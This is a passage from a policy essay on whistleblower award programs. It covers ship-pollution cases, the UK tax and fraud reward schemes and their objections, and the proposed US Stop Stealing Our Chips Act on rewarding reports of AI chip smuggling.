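That explains why sailors avoid reporting to the company, but the Act also rewards waiting. Sailors are paid only if there is an American conviction, and each further port call with a false record book can add another charge. In the *Aquarosa* case, the US government acknowledged that some awards had been smaller because the ship had made only one American visit. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and the same rule would suit ships if judges first asked whether the sailor had a safe way to report sooner.

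Some judges already reduce awards on such grounds. In a Texas case, a sailor signed a declaration that he knew of no violations, then gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs a few days later. The judge cut the requested award from $500,000 to $200,000.

In *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. Ltd* (2020), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida halved the requested award of $750,000 to avoid a "windfall". The whistleblower, a crew member of the *Diamond Queen*, had taken part in at least one discharge, and other crew members had also helped investigators. The judge added that the company had promised not to retaliate. But that promise did not bind other companies or recruitment agencies, which might refuse to hire him.

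Defence lawyers also suspect that the money tempts crew to invent or exaggerate violations. An engineer could fit a magic pipe himself and then photograph it. Keeping the award below the fine would prevent this in a cartel, but not on a ship, where the company pays the fine and the engineer collects the award. Protection therefore has to come from checking the evidence. Tank levels and alarm records covering months are much harder to fake than a photograph, and anyone who staged a discharge would risk prison. Kohn knows of no reported case in which a whistleblower was punished for false information, but some fakes may have gone undetected.

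The objection about witnesses is harder to answer. Investigators keep crew members in the United States for months because a witness who sails away may never return. Lopez spent eight months in Maryland on full pay, though his wages were sometimes late, and he could hope for an award. Other crew members also had to stay in Baltimore, and the five who had their own lawyer were never considered for an award.

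### Whether dumping has fallen

Nobody seems to have measured whether the awards reduced dumping, and, as with fraud, the number of cases does not show whether they did. John Cruden, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Center for Public Integrity that the steady flow of cases suggested the Coast Guard was finding only part of the problem.

Cases have continued since then. In September 2026 two companies pleaded guilty over the container ship *MSC Samira III*, whose engineers had bypassed the separator or made it give false readings between June 2024 and January 2025. The court fined them $1.75 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case*. In November the Coast Guard was investigating a possible magic pipe on the cruise ship *MSC Poesia*, though prosecutors had charged nobody.

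Heavy penalties have not always changed a company's behaviour. Some of Overseas Shipholding's vessels kept dumping during the government's three-year investigation of the company. Princess Cruises later paid another $20 million for breaking the terms of its probation, and its ships were still dumping plastic, according to Whistleblower Network News.

The rewards show some signs of deterring dumping. Blank Rome reported that companies were trying harder to persuade crews to report problems internally, and were then correcting the record book and informing the country where the ship was registered, as a reward program should lead them to do. But the rewards give an owner little reason to behave well on ships that never visit the United States, so some of the dumping may have moved to other routes.

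### Rewards that almost nobody claimed

American wildlife laws also offer rewards, and some of them apply to animals and plants taken illegally abroad. GAO found that the two agencies responsible, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reported only 27 rewards in the 11 years to 2017. The rewards totaled $205,500, an average of about $7,600, which is roughly a twentieth of the average ship award.

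The Fish and Wildlife Service had about $7 million in its reward account, and NOAA had $18 million in a fund that could pay for rewards, among other things. But most of the agencies' websites did not mention rewards, partly because officials feared getting too many poor tips. Rewards therefore could not motivate insiders who had never heard of them. The agencies mainly used the money to thank people who had already come forward. One recipient, a courier who exposed a reptile-smuggling ring out of concern for the animals, did not know at first that a reward was possible.

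Fish and Wildlife agents also had little guidance on how much to offer. One asked for $10,000 for a source who had informed on a major trafficker, and a supervisor cut the amount to $1,000 without explanation. By contrast, prosecutors in ship cases regularly ask for large awards, and judges usually grant them.

By July 2020 both agencies had advertised the rewards online and improved their procedures, and GAO considered all seven of its recommendations fulfilled. Publicity may not be enough to attract informants, because the rewards come from fines, and wildlife fines are often small. A major investigation into rhino horn and ivory trafficking had produced over 30 convictions by 2018 but only a little over $2 million in fines, close to what the *Aquarosa*'s owner and operator paid in a case involving one ship. The Fish and Wildlife Service could still offer larger rewards, since the Endangered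 Species Act doesn't cap them and the agency can use fines from earlier cases.

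## Britain's refusal to pay, and the objections tested

Like the American wildlife agencies, Britain long had rewards that few people knew about. Its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), paid informants at its own discretion. *A price on information*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the scheme as not widely publicised. The competition authority has offered money for reports of cartels since 2008. But in 2014 Britain's financial regulators advised Parliament against American-style awards, and opponents in other countries still give much the same reasons.

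### The advice of 2014

After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission asked for research into whether American awards worked. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) carried it out with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. They visited the American agencies in autumn 2013, seconded an employee to the SEC, and published their conclusions in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014).

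Some of their reasons were practical. Awards went only to the few people whose information led to a fine. The American agencies had not seen a significant rise in the number or quality of reports, and their programs were complex and expensive to run. Awards could also undermine the internal reporting systems that the regulators wanted firms to build.

The regulators also saw moral hazards. Opportunists might pass on rumours, and traders might lure others into insider dealing in order to report them. Defence lawyers could attack the credibility of a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. Paying well-off financiers perhaps millions of pounds to do what was arguably already their duty would break with British norms.

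The regulators predicted that awards "will not encourage whistleblowing", but the evidence was too thin for such a firm conclusion. The SEC program was less than three years old and had paid very few people, so little evidence either way could be expected. The regulators also feared more reports from opportunists, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the number of reports would not rise.

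The British regulators' best argument against awards was that fewer than 1% of whistleblowing cases in Britain led to a financial penalty. Most led to action by the regulators' supervisory staff instead. If an insider has a 1% chance of being paid, an award of £1 million is worth only £10,000 on average. American-style awards would have done little in Britain unless the regulators also fined more firms. The FCA's whistleblowing cases also rose by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without any awards.

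In June 2018 the National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for awards, wrote to the Bank's governor that the advice contained misleading information. The PRA's chief executive, Woods (2018), replied that opinions on awards reflect local norms, and that whistleblowing rules are meant to let people speak up without fear and should not be judged by the size of the resulting fines. The reply did not defend the evidence in detail.

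### The change of course

*The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024) tested the 2014 objections against American and Canadian experience. Lockhart, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank, interviewed 39 officials, lawyers, whistleblowers and others. She concluded that awards bring in more useful information and deter crime if they are large enough and come with safeguards. Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, said the research made an "unanswerable" case for reform, according to the law firm Ashurst.

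That overstates the evidence. Lockhart cites a rise of almost 50% in tips to the SEC in 2023 as one of her main pieces of evidence that awards increase reporting, but two senders supplied more tips than the whole increase. Of the eight interviewees who thought awards deterred crime, four were whistleblowers' lawyers. The studies of company accounts that she also cites are better evidence.

Ephgrave also warned of a "brain drain" of intelligence to the United States. More than 700 British whistleblowers have used the American system since 2012, according to the National Whistleblower Center. That is about 50 a year, far fewer than the around 1,200 cases the Financial Conduct Authority expected in 2014. But people hoping for an American award may have some of the most valuable information.

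HMRC moved first. In November 2025 it launched the Strengthened Reward Scheme, set up with help from the IRS, according to *IRS Says It Helped Set Up UK Whistleblower Reward Scheme* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons gives 6 April 2026 as the date it took effect. Under the terms in HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, an informant can receive 15 to 30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if HMRC collects at least £1.5 million.

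If an employee's report led HMRC to collect £10 million in tax and £4 million in penalties and interest, the reward would be between £1.5 million and £3 million. Under the older scheme, which still covers smaller cases, HMRC paid informants a total of £852,438 in the year to March 2025, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *HMRC Whistleblower Reward Program*. That total is less than the SEC's average award per recipient in 2025.

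Unlike the SEC, HMRC does not guarantee a reward to an informant who meets the conditions. It can refuse to pay if it might already have known the information or could have found it through routine checks. An insider has no way of judging whether either is true. HMRC also does not reward anonymous informants or people who planned and started the evasion.

HMRC also excludes anyone legally required to disclose the information or keep it secret. Yet its *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants* promotes a webinar for accountants and lawyers, who are especially likely to have such duties, so some of the professionals HMRC hopes to attract may not qualify.

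The scheme is too new to judge by its payments. HMRC pays only once it has collected the tax and resolved the matter, and it warns informants that this could take years.

Other agencies are following. On 12 October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation on the design of an SFO reward scheme that would be open to people anywhere in the world (*Whistleblowing*, 2026). The government is asking who should qualify, whether to cap rewards, and whether to criminalise false reports and the harassment of whistleblowers (Ward-Brennan, *'Moral hazard'*, 2026). The consultation closes on 8 January 2027. Linklaters reports that even the FCA's chief executive has said he is "not in principle opposed" to paying whistleblowers.

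The SFO would pay for information that leads to a corporate conviction, according to *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (Hodge, 2026). If the government means this literally, insiders would be less likely to receive an award than under the False Claims Act, where most successful suits end in a civil settlement.

A low cap on rewards would be worse. The competition authority raised its maximum reward for reporting a cartel from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023, but a purely self-interested banker who expects to lose £2 million by reporting would stay silent even if certain to receive £250,000.

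### False reports

A false report that fails takes up investigators' time and may harm someone's reputation. One that gets an innocent company punished also weakens deterrence, because companies gain less from obeying the law if they may be punished anyway. Suppose the sanction for fraud is £50 million and a guilty company has a 20% chance of incurring it. If innocent companies are never punished, however many false reports are made against them, committing fraud raises a company's expected sanction by £10 million. If false reports give innocent companies a 5% chance of the same sanction, committing fraud raises it by only £7.5 million.

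The temptation to lie also depends on the chance of success. A false report with a 1% chance of winning a £2 million award is worth £20,000 on average. If the liar also has a 10% chance of a conviction that would cost them £500,000, their expected loss is £50,000, which is more than the expected gain. An offence of false reporting could therefore offset the temptation of a large award, but it should cover only people who know their report is false.

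The most useful safeguard is to pay only after enforcement succeeds, because a rumour then earns nothing. HMRC pays informants from tax it has collected, so a fabricated story would have to survive a tax investigation. Lockhart lists other safeguards, including minimum case sizes, a requirement for original information, and reports made under penalty of perjury. The regulators feared entrapment, which is harder to profit from when the person who started the wrongdoing cannot claim a reward, as is the case at HMRC.

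Nyreröd and Spagnolo find little or no evidence that whistleblowers commonly fabricate claims. However, they rely partly on the National Whistleblower Center, and no count would include fabrications that went undetected. Dey and colleagues provide better evidence in a study of American court rulings, where stronger incentives did not seem to attract mainly worthless suits. But they judge suits partly by how many were settled, and companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost of fighting them. The laboratory experiments on awards mostly test whether people report real wrongdoing, so they provide little evidence about lying.

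### Paid witnesses in court

Jo Mackie, a partner at the law firm Michelmores, told Ward-Brennan that the SFO's scheme would be "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a paid whistleblower's motives. The problem is more serious for the SFO than for HMRC because the SFO has to convince juries, while HMRC can often collect unpaid tax without a criminal trial. American antitrust officials raised the same concern in a 2011 review of whether to reward people who report cartels.

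For crimes with several participants, Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest that the authority pay the first person to report, then offer immunity but no money to a second, who would testify in court. This would not work where only one insider knows what happened.

The prospect of an award is also less of a problem when the insider brings evidence beyond his own word. The engineer on the *Aquarosa* hoped for an award, but his photographs and tank records did not depend on his honesty. A jury could reasonably doubt a banker who has only his own account of an unrecorded conversation. The SFO could reduce this problem by using tips mainly to find documents and other witnesses.

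Some white-collar crime lawyers are more positive about the SFO proposal and consider it a significant and "inevitable" step (Hodge, 2026, *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*).

### Whether employees bypass their employers

Companies often object that an employee who could earn an award will go straight to the government, or wait until a small problem grows into a valuable case. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite 83% as the share of SEC whistleblowers who had first reported internally, and the SEC has since put it at about three-quarters. The National Whistleblower Center reviewed False Claims Act suits and found that 113 of 126 relators had first gone to a supervisor.

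These figures cover only people who eventually went to the government. They show that most had not bypassed their employer, but not whether awards led more people to bypass theirs. Whistleblowers also have a reason to say they reported internally, because the SEC may then pay them more. A better test would compare the number of internal reports at the same companies before and after the program began.

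As for waiting, the SEC's penalty for delay discourages it, but the False Claims Act can still reward it.

The objection also depends on companies dealing properly with what employees tell them. The American bank Wells Fargo received about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming its sales incentives, the practice behind its fake accounts scandal. Regulators concluded that the bank had missed several chances to act from 2010 onwards, and the fraud became widely known only in 2016. Some companies may also reward employees for keeping quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), whom Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances.

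Awards may push companies to improve their internal systems, since an employee whose concern is resolved has less reason to report it outside the company. Before HMRC's scheme took effect, forensic accountants at Pinsent Masons advised British businesses to review how they handled employees' concerns. The fall in reported control weaknesses after the SEC program began and shipowners' efforts to encourage internal reports are both consistent with this effect, though neither proves that the systems improved.

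### Whether money crowds out conscience

Wallmeier's 2023 review concludes that rewards increase reporting, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they crowd out intrinsic motivation. The size of the reward may explain much of the disagreement. Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared people's willingness to report under different legal incentives, including protection, a duty to report, and small and large rewards. A reward of $1,000 slightly reduced willingness to report, while $1 million increased it. Among people who felt no moral obligation to report, a low reward was less effective than protection or a legal duty alone.

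In a field experiment in Afghanistan, Fiorin (2019) paid teachers to report on their co-workers. Schmolke and Utikal (2018), Farrar, Hausserman and Rennie (2019), and Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested rewards in a laboratory or asked people what they would do. Nyreröd and Spagnolo summarise these studies.

| Experiment | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiorin | About $1.30 | Crowding out |
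| Feldman and Lobel | $1,000 | Slightly less reporting |
| Feldman and Lobel | $1 million | More reporting |
| Farrar and colleagues | $56,000 for reporting tax evasion | Greater intention to report |
| Schmolke and Utikal | 10 or 50 points, exchanged for money | More reporting at both levels |
| Butler and colleagues | Points exchanged for euros | More reporting, no crowding out |

The insider's formula can explain why small rewards backfire. Suppose offering money lowers the value an insider places on moral motives by £40,000. To make up for this, the award has to exceed £200,000 if the chance of payment is 20%, and £800,000 if it is 5%. The smallest reward under HMRC's new scheme, £225,000, would be enough at 20% but far too little at 5%.

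Nyreröd and Spagnolo note that the smallest possible American award is around $100,000, well above the sums that reduced reporting in experiments. This comparison overstates the gap, because a real insider has to discount the award for the chance of never receiving it. Only one of the five studies paid people to report on actual colleagues. It did find crowding out, but its reward was $1.30, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a £1 million reward.

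They also note that whistleblowers can turn the money down, as a Deutsche Bank employee did with a large SEC award. Refusing the award protects the whistleblower's sense of having acted on principle, but it may not convince colleagues, who can suspect anyone of reporting for money once a reward is on offer.

Other people's opinions seem to influence how well rewards work. Spagnolo and Nyreröd report that in the experiment by Butler and colleagues, rewards had a stronger effect when the public could see the harm and judge the whistleblower. An employee who exposes an obvious danger may therefore feel less embarrassed about accepting money than one who exposes a technical breach.

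### Secrets that several people must keep

A cartel depends on every member staying silent. If five people know about it and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of staying secret. If an award lowers each person's chance to 80%, the cartel's chance falls to 33%. People can work this out before they form a cartel, so an award can deter them even if nobody ever claims it.

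Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo (2012) tested this in a laboratory, with participants acting as competing firms that could agree to fix prices. Rewards for reporting significantly reduced the number of cartels. Participants in such games are usually strangers, but real cartel members may have dealt with each other for years. In Abbink and Wu's bribery game, rewards were much less effective when the same people met repeatedly.

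South Korea's competition authority introduced rewards in 2002 with a maximum of $19,000 and received fewer than ten reports in the first four years, according to Lockhart. It raised the maximum to $94,000 in 2003, about $1 million in 2005 and $2.8 million in 2012. Researchers think the increases are a large part of why South Korea became one of the most active countries in pursuing cartels. Other changes in enforcement may have contributed, but the low number of early reports is consistent with the evidence that small rewards achieve little.

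Britain's own cartel rewards should have provided similar evidence. But when Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed such schemes in 2019, the competition authority released no data on its rewards, citing the confidentiality of informants. Most agencies elsewhere publish at least the number and average size of their rewards.

### The case for protection without payment

The best argument for protecting whistleblowers without paying them is that protection can help all of them, including the vast majority whose reports never lead to a fine. It also encourages people to raise problems early, when a regulator can correct them without punishing anyone, whereas awards are paid only once there is a violation large enough to sanction. Without an award, defence lawyers can't argue that a witness came forward for the money. According to the FCA and PRA, whistleblowers said they wanted better protection for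 everyone rather than large payments to a few.

British law already gives whistleblowers substantial protection on paper. An employment tribunal can award them unlimited compensation. Since 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has introduced rules requiring banks and insurers to make a named board member accountable for protecting whistleblowers and to ensure that contracts do not deter staff from speaking up.

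In practice, protection has often failed. Research in 2020 by the whistleblowing charity Protect found that 70% of whistleblowers in British financial services had been victimised or dismissed, or had felt forced to resign, after reporting internally. The true rate may be lower, because people who contact a charity are more likely than others to be in trouble. In an American study of over 1,000 people who reported corporate fraud, 42% moved to a different industry afterwards. A tribunal can compensate someone for a dismissal but can do little about other employers who quietly decline to hire them.

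Separating the effect of protection from that of payment requires evidence in which only one of them changes. The FCA's cases more than doubled between 2011 and 2013 without awards, so reporting can grow a lot without them. But most of those cases led to no penalty, and the figures do not show whether senior insiders with evidence of serious crime came forward. In the United States, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection without adding awards, though other things changed too. Feldman and Lobel's experiment is the most direct comparison. It favours protection over a small reward, but a large reward over both.

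Protection therefore seems the better tool for everyday concerns, which are numerous and rarely lead to fines. Large awards are better suited to the few insiders who know of serious violations and expect to lose their careers by reporting them. British regulators treated the two as alternatives in 2014, but an employer's duty not to retaliate takes no money from an award program. The 2026 consultation covers both employment protection and SFO rewards, which is sensible because an award that arrives years later comes too late to replace the wages of someone who has just been dismissed.

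## The bill to reward reports of smuggled AI chips

Both houses of the US Congress have worked on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The bill copies much of the SEC's award program.

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's. Chinese factories cannot make enough chips of similar quality, so the American government restricts which chips China can buy to try to slow its AI development, especially for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these export controls. Nobody may send a controlled chip to China without a licence, even from a third country. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

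The government sometimes changes which chips it restricts. In January 2026, the Trump administration planned to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, while a House committee advanced a bill to block the newer Blackwell chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

### How violations stay hidden

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses end-use checks to verify that buyers use American goods as their licences require. But a buyer can pass an inspection and move the chips later. In *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Erich Grunewald argues that BIS and the chip industry mostly do not know when smuggling happens or who is responsible.

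In the largest known case, the Chinese company Huawei, which is under American sanctions, used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These were enough for over a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, far more than Chinese factories could have supplied at the time. The scheme came to light only by chance, when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work. By then Huawei was already building the dies into its products.

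In March 2025 an anonymous tip led the authorities in Singapore to arrest three people for smuggling $390 million worth of AI servers. Grunewald takes this as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. But the tip could have come from a competitor, and whoever sent it could not have expected an American award. The case is good evidence that one tip can expose a large shipment, but weaker evidence that authorities need to pay for tips.

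Smugglers can also move chips quickly. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, a sales manager and an outside contractor. The prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $510 million reached China through a Southeast Asian buyer in about three weeks in spring 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

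### What the bill offers

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. On May 20, 2026, the Senate passed an amended version, which the Congressional Record printed as the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS pay people whose original information led to a fine 10 to 30% of the amount it collects.

Foreigners can claim an award, which is essential because most violations happen abroad. The information can come from someone's own analysis as well as from inside knowledge, so the engineers who took apart the Huawei chip might have qualified. People can report anonymously without a lawyer, whereas the SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers to have one. BIS can still require them to identify themselves before it pays.

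BIS has 60 days after receiving a report to decide whether it is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the servers would have reached China well before that deadline. BIS could act faster on an urgent tip, but the bill doesn't require it to.

Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation could sue their employer in federal court for reinstatement, their legal costs and double their lost pay. This would help an employee in California more than one in Malaysia, where an American court may have little power over the employer. Like foreign sailors, many people who see smuggling would have to rely on the award.

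The bill's rules on compliance staff are poorly suited to chip smuggling. Staff who check a company's customers are among the most likely to notice a front company, but the bill generally bars awards for information learned through compliance or internal audit work. One exception applies if the whistleblower reasonably believed that a report was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", but the main danger of chip smuggling is to national security. Another applies if the company was obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, to qualify for an award, they must report the problem internally and wait 120 days, and the chips could be in China long before then.

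### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), as Rounds and Warner introduced it, set tighter deadlines for BIS. Representative Tom Kean, a Republican, sponsors the House version. Its June 2026 text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would guarantee whistleblowers more in large cases but nothing in small ones.

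| | Senate, introduced 2025 | Senate, passed May 2026 | House, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award of 10–30% | BIS may pay | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | None | None | Above $1 million |
| Time limit for an investigation | 180 days, unless complex | A "reasonable" time | A "reasonable" time |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
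| Report under penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
| Money the fund keeps at year end | None | Estimated unpaid awards | $100 million, or more if pending awards require it |

The most serious weakness of the Senate's text is that it says BIS "may" pay an award. The 10% minimum applies only if BIS decides to pay, so an insider whose tip leads to a $100 million fine could receive nothing. The House version would guarantee that person at least $10 million. But a fine of $800,000 could bring an award of $80,000 to $240,000 under the Senate's text and none under the House's.

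The Senate also made updates less frequent, setting them at every 90 days, though the announcement from Senator Mike Rounds' office, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, still gave the interval as 30 days. Updates every 90 days would improve on the SEC program, where applicants often wait years without hearing anything.

The House version forbids employers to obstruct reports to the Commerce Department, as the SEC's rules do for reports about securities. It also protects employees who have reported a problem only to their employer. The Senate version defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Department, so an employee fired for raising a problem only with a manager might have no claim.

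Both versions call for rewarding information that leads BIS to seize smuggled goods, but they calculate awards only from fines. Someone who helps BIS seize $50 million of servers from a reseller with no other assets would apparently get nothing.

### How large the awards could be

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Grunewald notes that TSMC may face a fine of $1 billion over the Huawei dies. If BIS collected the full amount, an award of 10% to 30% would be $100 million to $300 million, and the maximum would exceed the SEC's record award of $279 million. A TSMC employee who expected to lose $5 million by reporting would need a 5% chance of the minimum award to break even.

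Penalties are far lower in most years. Since fiscal 2011, annual penalties for export violations have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. If whistleblower cases produced all the penalties in a median year, BIS could pay at most $8.7 million in awards, about a seventh of what the SEC awarded in 2025, its lowest total in recent years. If tips led to a third of the penalties, the maximum would be $2.9 million.

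The median is a poor guide for an insider who knows of a very large violation, because the award depends on the fine for that particular violation. It matters more to someone who knows of an ordinary violation, or who judges the program by what it has already paid.

BIS would pay awards from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. Under the Senate's text, the fund would receive a fine only if the case depended on a whistleblower's information or began because of it. Grunewald points to the penalties that BIS already collects and expects the fund to take perhaps one or two years to build up. It could take longer, because fines from BIS's other cases would not go into it. BIS would have to cover the start-up costs from its ordinary budget.

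Penalties from criminal cases may not go into the fund either, because the Justice Department prosecutes those cases and the fund receives fines from actions brought by the Secretary of Commerce. Grunewald suggests changing the bill so that the fund also receives criminal penalties. Even then, the penalties in a case like Supermicro's may be small if prosecutors charge only individuals, who can rarely pay as much as a company.

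### Resellers beyond American reach

Chip smuggling often seems to involve small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine from them, and many could not afford a fine proportionate to the offence.

Suppose a Malaysian reseller sends $50 million of servers to China. BIS could fine the company up to $100 million, but if it can collect only $2 million, the award would be between $200,000 and $600,000. A clerk who expects to lose $200,000 by reporting would need a 33% chance of the highest award, or a 100% chance of the lowest, to break even.

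Grunewald accepts that people have little reason to report violators whom BIS cannot fine. But BIS already penalises many violators, and the major server makers and distributors are typically based in the United States. Many foreign companies also have assets there or depend on US banks.

This is convincing for companies like TSMC and Supermicro. The clerk might also earn a larger award, because the bill covers fines on anyone who helped cause a violation. If the clerk's emails showed that an American supplier knew where the servers were going, BIS could fine the supplier. But a careful smuggler will hide the destination from the supplier, and then BIS can fine only the reseller.

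The Coast Guard can hold a ship in an American port until the owner posts a bond, an advantage BIS lacks. BIS can cut a foreign company off from American goods, which may hurt the company more than a fine, but this raises no money for an award. Awards for reporting breaches of an international AI agreement would be hard to fund for the same reason.

### Too many tips and too few investigators

If BIS cannot investigate the leads it has, more leads may not help. Grunewald replies that insiders would also supply better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time. BIS's funding rose 23% for fiscal 2026, it plans to hire more agents, and the new fund could pay for investigating tips.

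The SEC's experience supports part of this reply, since its whistleblowers have saved staff a lot of work in some cases. But the SEC also received about 12,000 tips from two people in 2025. A similar number would be harder for BIS to handle, because it had a total budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025 and would have to assess every report within 60 days. The bill lets BIS ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, but BIS would struggle to enforce a ban against someone who reports anonymously.

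On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved other bills that could help. They would station more export officers abroad, raise civil penalties and give BIS ten years to bring a case, according to the committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Higher penalties would also increase awards, and the longer time limit would help BIS pursue violations that stay hidden for years.

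### An agency that keeps the fines

Once BIS has paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the fund on enforcement in general. Grunewald worries that this would tempt BIS to seek unjust penalties to raise revenue, and recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's basic costs. The Senate kept the provision that allows spending on general enforcement.

Because only fines from whistleblowers' cases enter the fund, BIS would gain by taking good tips seriously. But it would also gain by paying as little as possible. On a $100 million fine, a 10% award leaves $20 million more in the fund than a 30% award, and under the Senate's text BIS could refuse to pay at all. Money left over at the end of the year goes to the Treasury, which limits how much BIS can build up. The House's mandatory award would remove the worst of the problem, which is BIS's power to pay nothing.

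Grunewald considers it highly unlikely that people would stage violations, because BIS pays awards only from the violator's penalties. As on ships, an employee could still stage a violation at the employer's expense. The bill bars awards for information obtained through a crime, but Grunewald points out that its exceptions may be too broad. As written, someone who obtained information illegally might still qualify by telling a supervisor and waiting 120 days.

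### The Treasury's program

People who report chip smuggling can already earn an award in some cases. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, runs an award program for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. Congress created the program in 2020 and expanded it in 2022. BIS has also encouraged people to report export violations to it.

The program pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil fine from BIS alone does not count. It also excludes export violations with no clear link to money laundering or sanctions. An engineer might therefore have no claim after discovering that an American company shipped chips without a licence and took payment openly through its usual bank. Grunewald adds that BIS already has contacts with exporters and freight companies, whose staff may never have heard of FinCEN.

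The overlap is a reason to coordinate the two programs, but the new one would still be useful. The House version, unlike the Senate's, would let BIS pay whistleblowers for related cases that other agencies bring. This would matter to an insider who cannot know which agency will act.

### Who exposed Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023. Bloomberg analysed customs records and found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware (described in Dubitsky, 2026, *Nvidia*). Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, but Bloomberg found that the chips kept arriving (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

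Deutscher (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* that in late November 2026 Bloomberg used regulatory filings to link Megaspeed to a data centre campus in China that held smuggled Nvidia chips. On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that some of the company's chips had reached China but that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

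None of the main evidence is known to have come from a whistleblower. Besides Bloomberg's records, much of it came from Culper Research, a short seller that published a report on Megaspeed in May 2026. Reporters may have had confidential sources, particularly for the *New York Times* report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after adding it to an internal block list.

Insiders had relevant facts. Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that the company's checks on Megaspeed had raised no "red flags", even though Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). An employee who doubted such a customer could have warned BIS long before the press did, but might not have qualified for an award if they had learned of the problem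 through compliance work.

The affair also suggests that a chip program would attract not only insiders but also outside analysts, who can find suspicious shipments in public records. Their tips could be valuable, but analysts who have already bet against Nvidia's shares do not need an award to publish their findings.

Insiders must also believe that BIS will act on their reports. *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, blames the Commerce Department, which would run the program. Neither version of the bill would let whistleblowers sue a violator themselves if BIS ignored them.

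### Where the bill stands

The idea has had broad support. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee endorsed a proposal to urge BIS to start paying for tips about chip smuggling, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's bill 43 to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed its own version in May without opposition. The House received the Senate's bill the next day and held it "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee, as Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows.

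In June, Kean filed an amendment to add the House version to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House passed its defence bill in July, mainly along party lines, but the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). It is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the awards.

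Negotiators have also been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as location signals or audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act calls only for "periodic" audits, which could give a buyer time to move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive. Insiders could report that kind of deception, as well as schemes that no location check would catch, such as Huawei's use of front companies to order dies.

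If neither the defence bill nor another law includes the awards before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the Act will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

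## Paying people who report dangerous AI development

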